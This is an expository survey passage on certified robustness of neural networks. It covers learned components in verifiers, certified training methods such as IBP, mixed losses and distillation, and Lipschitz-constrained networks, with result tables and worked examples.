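The experiments used maximum-norm perturbations and a small network with two convolutional and two fully connected layers. SVHN is a collection of photographs of house numbers. Kolter and Wong's earlier method also trains on a dual bound, but it computes the multipliers for each image instead of learning to predict them. The table gives error rates, so a verified error of at most 4.44% means a certified accuracy of at least 95.56%.

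| Dataset and radius | Training | Clean error | Error under PGD | Verified error bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | Ordinary | 0.77% | 52.94% | 100% |
| | Adversarial | 0.60% | 4.66% | 100% |
| | Kolter and Wong | 1.80% | 4.11% | 5.82% |
| | Predictor-verifier | 1.20% | 2.87% | 4.44% |
| SVHN, 0.01 | Ordinary | 6.57% | 87.45% | 100% |
| | Adversarial | 7.04% | 23.63% | 100% |
| | Kolter and Wong | 20.38% | 33.74% | 40.67% |
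| | Predictor-verifier | 16.59% | 33.14% | 37.56% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.03 | Ordinary | 26.27% | 99.99% | 100% |
| | Adversarial | 39.00% | 68.08% | 100% |
| | Predictor-verifier | 51.36% | 67.28% | 73.33% |

As far as Dvijotham and colleagues knew, the CIFAR-10 bound was the first non-trivial one for that dataset at this radius, but the network misclassified more than half of the unaltered images.

A bound of 100% for adversarial training means that this verification method proved nothing about those networks, not that they fail on every image. On SVHN, the adversarially trained network had an error of 23.63% under attack, compared with 33.14% for the predictor-verifier network, and it may well be the more robust of the two. The predictor-verifier network's error is proven to be at most 37.56%, but these results don't rule out a stronger attack on the adversarially trained network.

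Dvijotham and colleagues tested how much the learned multipliers contribute by comparing the three designs with κ set to 1 throughout. The better learned design improved on the constant one from 5.00% to 4.44% on MNIST, from 45.92% to 41.52% on SVHN and from 72.21% to 70.79% on CIFAR-10. The gains are modest, and with only one figure for each design, it is hard to tell how much of them is due to chance in training. Most of the improvement over adversarial training came from training on any bound at all, even a crude one, and later work had great success with interval bounds alone.

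The CIFAR-10 comparison also shows how much the results depend on κ. Even the constant verifier's 72.21% is lower, and so better, than the 73.33% in the main table, because the main table's network used κ = 0.5, which trades some provable robustness for a lower clean error (51% instead of about 60%).

Two bounds are reported on SVHN for what appears to be the same network, since the clean error and error under attack are identical. The multipliers predicted by the verifier network give a bound of 41.52%, and a fuller verification afterwards gives the 37.56% in the main table. The predicted multipliers are therefore good enough to train on but could be improved. On MNIST the two bounds are the same.

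The gain in speed was clearer. Predictor-verifier training matched Kolter and Wong's MNIST result in 6 minutes and reached its own best result in 20. Kolter and Wong's method took 5 hours on a somewhat weaker graphics card. Dvijotham and colleagues estimated the speed-up at roughly 25 times after allowing for the hardware. The trained MNIST networks were also quick to verify, with nearly optimal bounds after 15 milliseconds per image.

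### When the learned part is wrong

If a badly trained verifier network outputs μ = 0 for an image where 0.4 would have worked, the bound rises from −0.3 to 0.5 and the image is not certified. Certified accuracy falls, but no false certificate appears, and this would hold even if the verifier network had random weights.

An attacker who completely controls the verifier network's output can choose any multipliers, but every choice gives a valid bound, so the attack can only loosen the bound. At worst, a system that acts only on certified predictions stops acting on good ones, which is a kind of denial of service.

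One party can check a proof without trusting whoever proposed it. *Certified but Private* (2026) applies this idea to zero-knowledge proofs, which let a company convince a customer that its network has some property without revealing the weights. CROWN produces two straight lines for each unit, and a separate protocol verifies that the lines enclose the activation function.

The soundness of the bound depends entirely on the exact calculation being correct. Dvijotham and colleagues suggest solving the one-unit problem for difficult activation functions by trying points on a grid. A grid can miss the true maximum and make the bound too low, so this method is sound only if it includes an allowance for error.

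A learned judge is a neural network trained to output "robust" or "not robust" for each image, with a complete verifier's answers as training labels. Suppose it agrees with the verifier on 99% of held-out images. It would be much faster than the verifier, but its verdicts would not be proofs. About 10 of every 1,000 would be wrong, and the accuracy score doesn't identify which. The 99% is also an average over images like those in the held-out set, and an attacker can search for others. Because the judge is itself a neural network, a small change to an image may flip its verdict to "robust". This error would be a false claim of robustness rather than a missed proof, and ruling it out would require verifying the judge.

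A judge can still be useful for deciding which images a real verifier should try first. In that role its mistakes cost only time.

### Learned choices inside branch and bound

A learned model can also choose which unit to split at each step of branch and bound. *Fast and Complete* (2020) notes that the search is sound as long as the bound for each case is sound. A bad choice of unit can therefore waste a great deal of time, but it can't produce a false proof.

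The best splits come from strong branching, which tries every split, computes the resulting bounds and keeps the best. This is far too slow to do at every step, so *Neural Network Branching for Neural Network Verification* (Lu and Kumar, 2019) trains a network to imitate it. The trained model is a graph neural network, which passes information between connected nodes. Its input graph is the network being verified, with a node for each unit, so one trained model can handle classifiers of different sizes.

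Lu and Kumar tested the learned rule on CIFAR-10 classifiers against the best hand-designed rule at the time. On the hardest properties, which took the hand-designed rule more than 40 minutes each, the learned rule cut the average time from 3,128 to 1,577 seconds and the share of timeouts from about 41% to 22%. On a wider classifier, it also cut the average time by over 40%, but it timed out on 12.7% of the problems, while the hand-designed rule timed out on none. That comparison favors the hand-designed rule, because Lu and Kumar had used it to select the problems.

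Lu and Kumar also found that one bad choice tends to be followed by others, because the two cases that a split creates are much like the case before it. Their program therefore measures how much each split improves the bound, and uses a fast hand-designed rule when the improvement is too small.

Jaeckle, Lu and Kumar (2021), in *Neural Network Branch-and-Bound for Neural Network Verification*, added a second graph network that proposes multipliers. This resembles predictor-verifier training, except that the classifier is already trained. Any multipliers again give a valid bound. Together, the two models halved the number of branches and the verification time compared with several of the best methods then available.

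Hand-designed methods have since caught up. *Improved Branch and Bound for Neural Network Verification via Lagrangian Decomposition* (2021) introduced filtered smart branching, a rule that performs competitively with learned ones without the heavy computation needed to train them. It shortlists units using a quickly computed score, then tries a split on each. Davis, Zhou and colleagues (2026) report in *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* that it is still the best rule in α,β-CROWN. Their own improvement, which also isn't learned, tries splits two levels deep near the start of the search, where a bad choice does the most harm, and it solved up to 57% more problems. They think the main weakness of learned rules is that they must be trained beforehand, on data that may not resemble the next problem.

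Learned multipliers have not been widely adopted either. *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* (2026) describes α-CROWN as tuning its slopes afresh for each problem, and Ladner and colleagues list no trained proposer among the core techniques of α,β-CROWN. This is probably because gradient steps on a graphics processor have become fast enough to tune each proof from scratch.

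Tuning still slows training, however. *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow* (2025), on networks that help run electricity grids, uses plain CROWN bounds during training and skips slope tuning to save time. Predictor-verifier training was designed for this situation, because a learned guess is useful when many similar problems need quick answers.

Swisa and Katz (2025), in *Learning to Split*, looked for the same advantage in verification, where users often check many properties of one network. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards and penalties, to choose splits in the Marabou verifier. The penalty for each split is the number of further splits in that part of the search, divided by the maximum possible. Training from scratch brought no gain, so the model first learned to imitate existing rules and then improved on them by trial and error.

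On robustness queries for the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks, the learned rule cut average time by 5.88% compared with the strongest of Marabou's built-in rules and by 56.20% compared with the weakest. Against the strongest, it reduced timeouts from 144 to 122 out of 2,970 queries and saved about 20 seconds per query. The total saving of 17 hours exceeded the roughly two hours of training, but the gain is small. On the networks' original safety properties, 23 of 170 queries still timed out after an hour on a single processor. The best tools in the 2026 contest had no timeouts on ACAS Xu, though they ran on much better hardware.

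### Learned rules and learned certificates

A verifier also needs a rule for bounding each kind of activation function, like the triangle for the ReLU. Experts usually derive these rules by hand. *Cost-Driven Synthesis of Sound Abstract Interpreters* (Gu, Singh and Singh, 2025) uses language models to write them instead. An SMT solver, a program that decides formulas mixing logic and arithmetic, either proves a rule sound for all possible ranges or returns a counterexample. The language model then tries again, using the counterexample and a score for how unsound the rule was.

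This worked for HardSigmoid, a function made of three straight pieces for which no sound rule of this type existed. GPT-5 found one without any counterexamples, while Claude Opus 4 and Llama 4 Maverick needed many more rounds. When Gu and colleagues removed the score from Llama 4 Maverick's feedback, its rules stayed unsound. The generated rules certified the same share of images as hand-made rules where those existed.

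The solver can't handle curved functions such as GELU, a smooth relative of the ReLU, so Gu and colleagues checked those rules by hand. Their description of the GELU rule wrongly assumes that GELU never falls as its input grows, and so takes a unit's output range from GELU's values at the two ends of the input range. GELU is about −0.004 at −3 and 0 at 0, so for inputs between −3 and 0 the rule as described would give a lower limit of about −0.004, but GELU is about −0.17 at −0.75. A verifier applies such a rule to every GELU unit in every network, so one error could invalidate many certificates, whereas a bad multiplier invalidates only one proof.

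In control engineering, the learned object is often the certificate itself. A Lyapunov function assigns each state of a system a number that is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and falls with every step, which proves that the system settles at the target. Take a system that halves its state at each step, $x_{t+1}=0.5\,x_t$. The hidden units of the running example provide a Lyapunov function for it:

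$$V(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(x)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)=|x|,\qquad V(x_{t+1})-V(x_t)=-0.5\,|x_t|$$

A worse candidate, $V(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$, is zero for every negative state, so a verifier would reject it and could return $x=-0.5$ as a counterexample for further training. A barrier certificate is a similar function used to prove safety. It is negative at every starting state and positive at every unsafe one, and no step of the system can take it from negative to positive.

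For a neural certificate, these conditions are also inequalities that must hold over a whole region, so the verifiers for image classifiers can check them. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) describes how the verifier cuts the region into small boxes, computes a lower bound on each, and takes the smallest as the certified bound for the whole region. This suits systems with a few state variables much better than images with thousands of pixels, because the number of boxes can grow exponentially with the number of variables. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (2025) uses the same family of bounds for barrier functions. In *LLM2Cert* (2026), a language model proposes the certificate, and an SMT solver or the proof checker Lean verifies it.

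All of these checks need a description of how the system changes over time. *k-Inductive Neural Barrier Certificates for Unknown Nonlinear Dynamics* (2026) addresses systems with unknown equations. A model fitted to data can replace the missing equations, but a proof about the model applies to the real system only if there is a known bound on the model's error.

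## Training networks so that they can be certified

Even the best verifier proves little about a network trained in the ordinary way. Often the network isn't robust at the maximum-norm radii researchers usually test (0.1 and 0.3 for MNIST). Verifiers begin to fail at much smaller radii. In *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, α,β-CROWN certified an average of 81.6% of test digits at a radius of 0.006, but only 22.3% at 0.008.

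Adversarially trained networks withstand attacks, but verifiers can rarely prove that they are robust. Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024), in *CTBENCH*, compared training methods under equal conditions. Their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network kept 72.4% accuracy under attack at a radius of 2/255, but the branch-and-bound verifier MN-BaB, given 1,000 seconds per image, certified none of the first ten test images. Ten images are too few to rule out a certified accuracy of about 20%. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, tested similar networks on 500 images and certified 1.2% of them at 2/255 and none at 8/255. The certified share was 17.4% on TinyImageNet, a set of 64-by-64-pixel photographs in 200 classes, where the usual radius is only 1/255.

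The main obstacle is again the number of ReLUs whose inputs can take either sign within the perturbation set. Mao and colleagues estimated this number by running randomly perturbed copies of an image through the network and counting the units that switched. Networks trained adversarially had fewer of these units than networks trained ordinarily. Networks trained on interval bounds had far fewer still, about a third as many as networks trained with a strong form of adversarial training on MNIST at a radius of 0.1.

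### An upper bound on the loss

Certified training minimises an upper bound on the worst-case loss, whereas adversarial training minimises a lower one. The usual classification loss, cross-entropy, makes this easy because it depends only on differences between scores:

$$L=\log\Big(1+\sum_{j\neq y}\exp\big(f_j(x)-f_y(x)\big)\Big)$$

Suppose a verifier has proved that the correct class outscores class $j$ by at least $\underline{m}_j$ everywhere in the perturbation set. No difference $f_j-f_y$ can then exceed $-\underline{m}_j$, and the loss only grows as these differences grow, so

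$$\max_{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon} L(x')\;\le\;\log\Big(1+\sum_{j\neq y}\exp(-\underline{m}_j)\Big)$$

The right-hand side is an ordinary function of the weights, and gradient descent can reduce it. De Palma, Durand and colleagues note in *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* (2024) that the same step works for any loss that depends only on score differences and rises with the scores of the wrong classes.

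The two-unit network from earlier, with margin $1.5-\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$, has a loss of 0.20 at the unperturbed input $x=0$. The worst-case loss is 0.47, at either end of the range. An attack that stopped early at $x=0.8$ would give a loss of 0.40. Interval arithmetic proves only that the margin is at least −0.5, which gives an upper bound of 0.97 on the worst-case loss.

### Training on interval bounds

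In 2018, two groups, led by Gowal and by Mirman, trained networks with interval bound propagation (IBP). This method uses interval arithmetic to compute an upper bound on the loss, then minimises that bound. Each training step takes about twice as much computation as an ordinary one.

It may seem odd that such a loose bound works at all. The reason is that training changes the network until the bound fits it. Give the two hidden units in the example adjustable weights $a$ and $b$, both non-negative, so that the margin is

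$$m(x)=1.5-a\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-b\,\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$$

The true minimum is $1.5-\max(a,b)$, while interval arithmetic gives $1.5-a-b$, which is lower by the smaller of the two weights. Gradient descent on the interval bound shrinks both weights, and the bound becomes exact once either reaches zero. At that point one of the network's two units no longer contributes to the output, so the network can't respond to both positive and negative inputs.

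Something similar happens in real networks. Shi's group found that IBP training switches off many units, and the proofs become almost exact. Mao and colleagues' IBP network for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 had a certified accuracy of 55.99% and an accuracy under attack of 56.10%, so almost no inputs were undecided. But its clean accuracy was only 67.5%, compared with 91.3% for the same architecture after ordinary training.

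IBP training is also hard to start, because in a network with random weights the intervals widen from layer to layer and the loss can be very large. Gowal's group therefore raised ε gradually from zero, and later methods still do. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) describes a typical schedule for CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The network trains for one pass over the data at radius zero, then ε rises smoothly over 120 passes, and training continues at the full radius until pass 240. The step size drops only near the end. For 2/255, ε rises over 80 of the 160 passes.

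In 2021, Shi's group made training more stable by choosing initial weights that keep the growth of the intervals constant from layer to layer and by adding a penalty while ε rises. They also put batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's values using their average and spread over the current batch, before every ReLU. Most later work uses these additions with CNN7, a seven-layer network, because intervals stay narrower in shallow networks.

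CROWN-IBP (2020) tightens the bound with a moderate amount of computation. It computes interval ranges for the hidden layers, then makes a single CROWN pass backwards from the output. Full CROWN also needs a backward pass to find each hidden layer's range. The original version of CROWN-IBP had to bound the score difference for every class, which took too much computation with 200 classes. Xu's group later bounded the loss directly, so the computation no longer scaled with the number of classes.

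### Mixing an attack with a bound

A branch-and-bound verifier can prove robustness for a network whose interval bounds are fairly loose. Training the network until those bounds are exact is therefore unnecessary for certification, and it reduces accuracy. The most successful methods since 2023 train on a loss between the one reached by an attack and the certified upper bound, then use a strong verifier to prove robustness.

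The simplest of them, MTL-IBP, takes a weighted average of the two losses:

$$L_\alpha=(1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{attack}}+\alpha\,L_{\text{IBP}},\qquad 0\le\alpha\le 1$$

Setting α = 0 gives adversarial training, and α = 1 gives IBP training. De Palma and colleagues call a loss expressive if it moves continuously from the attack loss to the bound loss as α rises from 0 to 1, without ever decreasing.

A mixed loss is no longer an upper bound on the worst-case loss. With the early-stopping attack from the example, α = 0.01 gives a loss of about 0.41, which is below the true worst case of 0.47. A low training loss therefore doesn't by itself prove that the network is robust. Certificates remain sound, because the verifier checks the finished network and doesn't use the training loss.

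The best α depends strongly on the radius. In their own mixed method, Melis and colleagues used 0.01 for CIFAR-10 at 2/255, 0.5 at 8/255 and 0.005 for TinyImageNet. Even at a weight of 0.01, the interval loss can dominate. If the attack loss is 1 and the interval loss is 10,000, the weighted average is about 101, of which 100 comes from the interval loss. On TinyImageNet, lowering α raised both clean accuracy and accuracy under attack. Certified accuracy also rose at first, then collapsed as α fell further.

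Other expressive losses combine the ingredients differently:

- CC-IBP averages the score differences from the attack and from the intervals, then computes one loss from the result.
- Exp-IBP multiplies powers of the two losses, $L_{\text{attack}}^{\,1-\alpha}\,L_{\text{IBP}}^{\,\alpha}$. With losses of 1 and 10,000 and α = 0.01, this is only 1.1, so huge interval losses no longer dominate. De Palma and colleagues found that this matters in an 18-layer network trained on a short schedule with no gradual rise in ε. Exp-IBP reached almost 20% accuracy certified by intervals alone on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, whereas MTL-IBP achieved practically none.
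- SABR runs an attack, then computes interval bounds over a small box around the point it found.

In the two-unit example, suppose SABR's attack finds $x=1$ and the small box runs from 0.8 to 1. The second unit outputs zero throughout this box, so interval arithmetic gives a minimum margin of exactly 0.5, which is the true value, compared with −0.5 over the full range. However, the box covers only one end of the range. If the attack picked the wrong end in a less symmetrical network, the loss would not account for the worst input.

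TAPS splits the network rather than the input. It propagates intervals through the early layers, which overestimates the worst-case loss, and runs an attack on the later layers, which underestimates it, so the two errors partly cancel. STAPS does the same but starts from SABR's small box.

Mao and colleagues found that on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, MTL-IBP raised certified accuracy from IBP's 55.99% to 64.41% and clean accuracy from 67.5% to 78.8%. Its accuracy under attack was 67.69%, so the share of inputs that withstood the attack but could not be certified also grew, from about 0.1 to 3.3 percentage points. At 8/255, MTL-IBP's mixed loss improved clean accuracy by almost six points, but certified accuracy only from 35.28% to 35.41%.

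### Why tighter bounds can train worse networks

Researchers have often found that tighter upper bounds on the worst-case loss make worse training objectives, even though they approximate that loss more closely. Jovanović's group named this the paradox of certified training. For example, CROWN-IBP uses tighter bounds than plain IBP, but its certified accuracy at 8/255 was 32.59%, nearly three points lower.

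The figures from Mao and colleagues don't fully support the claim by Melis and colleagues that tighter relaxations are consistently worse. CROWN-IBP beat IBP by 1.1 points on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, by 2.3 points on TinyImageNet, and slightly in one of the two MNIST tests. But CROWN-IBP is only a partial test of the paradox, because it still uses intervals in the hidden layers. The mixed methods, which all rely on intervals, did better than CROWN-IBP in most settings.

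Jovanović's group attributed the paradox to losses that are discontinuous or highly sensitive to the weights. A discontinuity can arise with a single ReLU. Suppose its input is $z=x+b$, where $x$ lies between −1 and 1 and $b$ is an adjustable weight, and the margin grows with its output $a$. The verifier then needs a linear lower bound on $a$. CROWN usually takes $a\ge z$ if the input range reaches further above zero than below it, and $a\ge 0$ otherwise. For any $b$ near zero, the true minimum output is zero, and interval arithmetic finds it. But CROWN's lower bound jumps from 0 at $b=-0.01$ to −0.99 at $b=0.01$.

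The gradient doesn't reflect this jump. At $b=0.01$ the bound equals $b-1$, so following the gradient increases $b$, although decreasing it by 0.02 would improve the bound by almost 1. In a large network, a single training step can push many units across such thresholds. Interval bounds are continuous, although their slope can change abruptly.

Another explanation, compatible with this one, is that training with loose interval bounds pushes the network to become easy to verify, as it did with the weights $a$ and $b$, and training with tighter bounds does so less. Researchers measure this effect by propagation tightness, the width of the best possible bounds divided by the width of the interval bounds, computed on a locally linear version of the network. A value near 1 means that the interval bounds are almost exact. Earlier work by Mao's group found that only IBP-based training raises propagation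 tightness.

At small radii, however, Mao and colleagues found that certified accuracy fell steadily as propagation tightness rose, and the best networks had tightness close to zero. At large radii, they found no clear relation. This fits the results of the mixed losses, which push less strongly for tightness and help much more at 2/255 than at 8/255.

Balauca's group tried to remove the discontinuities by averaging the loss over small random changes to the weights. In the one-unit example, this turns the jump at $b=0$ into a slope that gradient descent can follow. Training with tight relaxations could be worthwhile because the resulting networks can in principle represent more functions. But Mao and colleagues describe the interval bound as the most effective one for training, and most researchers have kept it while reducing its influence on training.

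### Learning from a robust teacher

Two methods from 2026 use distillation to improve the attack part of the mixed loss. In distillation, one network (the student) learns to imitate another (the teacher). The teacher in both methods is an adversarially trained network with the same architecture as the student. It is accurate and hard to attack but almost impossible to certify.

De Palma's method, CC-Dist, adds a penalty to CC-IBP for differences between the teacher's and student's features, the activations just before the last layer. Ideally the penalty would use the largest difference over the perturbation set, but this is as hard to compute as the worst-case loss. CC-Dist instead mixes the student's features under attack with interval bounds on them, using the same α as the main loss.

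Over six runs on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, distillation raised average clean accuracy from 79.83% to 81.59% and certified accuracy from 63.51% to 64.43%. The gains were larger on TinyImageNet, where clean accuracy rose from 41.31% to 43.86% and certified accuracy from 26.45% to 27.61%. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, clean accuracy rose by about a point, but the change in certified accuracy was within the noise. On 1,000-class ImageNet, reduced to 64 by 64 pixels, CC-Dist also raised clean accuracy to 28.62% and certified accuracy to 14.12%.

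AD-CERT, the method of Melis and colleagues, imitates the teacher's class probabilities instead of its features:

$$L=(1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(P_{\text{teacher}}(x)\,\|\,P_{\text{student}}(x_{\text{attack}})\big)+\alpha\,L_{\text{IBP}}$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's. The student receives the attacked image, while the teacher receives the original. With ordinary labels, the attack loss keeps falling towards zero as the margin grows, so training keeps pushing the margin up. The teacher's probabilities give the margin a finite target. If the teacher gives the correct class 80% and another class 10%, the student's ideal score difference between the two is log 8, or about 2.1. Melis and colleagues suggest that this makes the loss smoother.

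The teacher's own robustness seems to have a small effect. Replacing the robust teacher with an ordinarily trained one lowered certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 from 35.85% to 35.37%. A more accurate teacher can also produce a worse student. When De Palma used a larger residual network as the teacher on TinyImageNet, it was more accurate than the usual teacher, but the student's certified accuracy fell from 27.40% to 26.09%.

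Melis and colleagues report that AD-CERT beats CC-Dist by up to 5.4 points of certified accuracy in a controlled comparison. That figure comes from their own rerun of CC-Dist at 2/255, which reached 59.80%, whereas De Palma reported 64.60% for the same method. They used a different teacher and acknowledge that further tuning might narrow the gap. Their rerun had 69.97% accuracy under attack, so its true robust accuracy lies between 59.80% and 69.97%. For AD-CERT, the range was 65.20% to 68.38%. AD-CERT's network was clearly easier to certify, but because the ranges overlap, it may not have been more robust.

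### Certified accuracy in 2026

The table gives clean accuracy followed by certified accuracy, in percent, for maximum-norm perturbations. All the networks are versions of CNN7. After ordinary training this architecture has a clean accuracy of 91.27% on CIFAR-10 and 47.96% on TinyImageNet.

| Training method | Source | Verifier | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
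| IBP | Mao and colleagues | MN-BaB | 67.49 / 55.99 | 48.51 / 35.28 | 26.77 / 19.82 |
| CROWN-IBP | Mao and colleagues | MN-BaB | 67.60 / 57.11 | 48.25 / 32.59 | 28.44 / 22.14 |
| SABR | Mao and colleagues | MN-BaB | 77.86 / 63.61 | 52.71 / 35.34 | 30.58 / 20.96 |
| TAPS | Mao and colleagues | MN-BaB | 74.44 / 61.27 | 49.96 / 35.25 | 28.64 / 21.58 |
| STAPS | Mao and colleagues | MN-BaB | 77.05 / 64.21 | 51.49 / 35.11 | 30.63 / 22.31 |
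| MTL-IBP | Mao and colleagues | MN-BaB | 78.82 / 64.41 | 54.28 / 35.41 | 35.97 / 27.73 |
| CC-Dist (first run) | De Palma | OVAL with α,β-CROWN bounds | 81.55 / 64.60 | 55.13 / 35.52 | 43.78 / 27.88 |
| AD-CERT | Melis and colleagues | α,β-CROWN | 79.21 / 65.08 | 53.69 / 35.84 | 40.06 / 28.19 |

AD-CERT has the highest certified accuracy in every column, but its lead over CC-Dist averages only 0.37 points. With 10,000 test images, the standard error of each figure is about half a point. The verifiers and their time limits also differ. OVAL had 600 seconds per image, while the other two had up to 1,000. CC-Dist has the higher clean accuracy in every column.

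Careful tuning can matter as much as a new method. Mao and colleagues corrected errors in how earlier programs handled batch normalisation and retuned every method. Plain IBP's certified accuracy at 2/255 rose from the previously reported 52.85% to 55.99%, a larger gain than is reported for most new methods over their predecessors. De Palma followed common practice and chose settings on the test images, which probably makes the reported figures slightly too high.

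The highest figure at 2/255 is 66.0%, which α,β-CROWN certified for one of Kaulen's contest networks. That network isn't in the table, and its clean accuracy was also higher than any listed there.

Progress has been uneven. From IBP to AD-CERT, certified accuracy rose by about nine points on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and by eight on TinyImageNet, but by only half a point on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The methods also tend to fail on the same images. Mao and colleagues trained six MNIST networks with different certified methods at a radius of 0.3, and 452 of the 10,000 test digits had no certificate from any of them. If the failures had been independent, almost no digits would have failed on all six networks. The overlap may arise because some images are inherently hard, or because all six methods rely on interval bounds.

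These results are all pointwise, and they predict performance on shifted data poorly. When Mao and colleagues tested their networks on digits with 15 kinds of corruption, certified training helped greatly with some, such as reducing images to their edges, but failed when the brightness changed. The networks with the highest certified accuracy weren't reliably the most accurate on corrupted digits.

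SortNet (2022), a different kind of network, does better at 8/255 than any in the table. Its guarantee rests on its architecture, which can never increase the distance between two inputs and so limits how fast the network's scores can change. Melis and colleagues quote a certified accuracy of 40.39% and a clean accuracy of 54.84% from the original SortNet paper. SortNet falls well behind at the smaller radii, with 56.94% certified on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and 18.18% on TinyImageNet. De Palma suspects that ReLU networks may have fundamental limits at 8/255.

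## Guarantees from Lipschitz bounds and from random noise

SortNet's guarantee comes from a Lipschitz bound, one of two ways to get a pointwise guarantee without analysing every unit. Such a bound converts the margin at an input into a certified radius, and the guarantee is deterministic and applies to the network itself. The other way, randomised smoothing, runs the network on many noisy copies of the input and takes a majority vote. Its certificate holds only with high probability and applies to the vote, not to the underlying network. Most work on both methods uses Euclidean distance, so the radii below are Euclidean unless stated otherwise.

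### From a margin to a radius

A function $F$ from images to vectors of class scores has Lipschitz constant $L$ if

$$\|F(x')-F(x)\|\le L\,\|x'-x\|\quad\text{for all } x, x'$$

Moving the image by a distance $r$ therefore moves the score vector by at most $Lr$. The margin falls fastest when the correct class loses exactly as much as its closest rival gains. Each of those changes is then at most $Lr/\sqrt2$, so the margin falls by at most $\sqrt2\,Lr$. The prediction can't change while this is smaller than the margin $m(x)$, which gives a certified radius of

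$$R=\frac{m(x)}{\sqrt2\,L}$$

With $L=1$ and a margin of 0.5, the radius is 0.35. For the maximum norm, Brau and colleagues' general formula has 2 in place of √2. The radius depends only on the ratio of the margin to $L$, so multiplying all the scores by ten leaves it unchanged, because both the margin and $L$ grow tenfold.

Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, puts the check at milliseconds per image, but the usual proof assumes exact arithmetic, which real hardware doesn't provide.

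Finding a good value for $L$ is the hard part. The Lipschitz constant of an affine layer is the spectral norm of its weight matrix, which is the largest factor by which the matrix stretches any vector. A ReLU has constant 1. If one layer stretches distances by a factor of at most 2 and the next by at most 3, together they stretch them by at most 6. The product of the layers' constants is therefore a valid bound for the whole network, but it is usually far too large.

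The two-unit network from earlier shows why. Its margin, $1.5-|x|$, has a Lipschitz constant of exactly 1, so the certified radius at $x=0$ is 1.5, which equals the true radius. (There is no √2 here because the network outputs the margin directly.) The first layer turns $x$ into $(x,-x)$, which stretches distances by √2, and the output layer, with weights −1 and −1, can stretch them by another √2. The product bound is therefore 2, which reduces the certified radius to 0.75, too small to prove robustness for $x$ between −1 and 1. The output layer stretches by the full √2 only when both hidden units rise together, which never happens in this network. In the modified example, where the units cancel and the margin is always 0.4, the product is again 2, so the certified radius is 0.2 even though no perturbation can change the answer.

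These errors multiply with depth. If the bound overstates the effect of each layer by a factor of 2, the certified radius of a ten-layer network is about a thousand times too small. According to Brau and colleagues, Szegedy's group calculated such bounds in its original work on adversarial examples and found them very large. More accurate methods exist, but they often rely on semidefinite programs, optimisation problems that become very slow to solve for large networks (ul Abdeen, Kekatos and Jin, 2025, *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks*). No estimate of $L$ can certify an ordinary network that isn't robust.

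Murray points out that power iteration, a common way to compute the spectral norm, approaches the true value from below. Stopping early can therefore give a Lipschitz constant that is too small and a certified radius that is too large. Gram iteration approaches the value from above, so it is safe to stop at any point.

### Layers that never stretch distances

The usual solution is to build the network entirely from layers with a Lipschitz constant of 1, so that the product of their constants is also 1, and then train it to have large margins. Dividing each weight matrix by its spectral norm gives it a Lipschitz constant of 1, but the matrix may still shrink vectors in most directions. After many layers, the differences between images, and therefore the margins, can become tiny. An orthogonal matrix avoids this problem because it only rotates or reflects vectors, which preserves their length.

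An ordinary gradient step doesn't keep a matrix orthogonal. Many methods therefore train an unrestricted matrix and compute the orthogonal one from it. The Cayley transform, for example, is

$$W=(I-A)^{-1}(I+A),\qquad A^\top=-A$$

In two dimensions, $A$ has a single free number $a$, and $W$ is a rotation by $2\arctan a$. Gradient descent can change $a$ freely while $W$ stays a rotation, but every training step requires a matrix inversion, which is slow for wide layers.

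*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) updates the orthogonal matrix directly, multiplying it at each training step by another orthogonal matrix close to the identity. Because the steps are small, a few matrix multiplications approximate this second matrix well. The method removes the accumulated approximation error after each pass over the data.

LipNeXt also had to replace convolutions, the layers that combine neighbouring pixels. The paper proves that a convolution on one channel, with the image wrapping around at its edges, preserves all distances only if it has a single non-zero weight, equal to 1 or −1. Such a convolution just shifts the image. LipNeXt therefore shifts some channels by one position in each of four directions and uses orthogonal matrices to mix the channels. Without the shifts, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 85.0% to 62.2%. In most channels, the network also uses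 absolute values instead of ReLUs, which map both −1 and −3 to zero and so lose the difference between them.

This design allowed 1-Lipschitz networks with one and two billion parameters to be trained, whereas most earlier ones had at most 32 million. On ImageNet, the larger network has a clean accuracy of 57.0% and a certified accuracy of 41.2% at a radius of 36/255, or about 0.14. Hu and colleagues describe this as a gain of 3% over earlier work. The best earlier network, BRONet, has 86 million parameters and reached a certified accuracy of 37.6%, or 40.7% with extra training images from a generative model. LipNeXt used no extra images, so 37.6% is the fairer comparison for the method, but the best certified accuracy rose by only half a point, from 40.7%. The improvement was clearer at a radius of 1, where certified accuracy rose from 14.2% to 22.4% and clean accuracy from 18.8% to 41.0%.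 The two networks compared at this radius differ in size by a factor of about 40, so much of the gain may come from scale.

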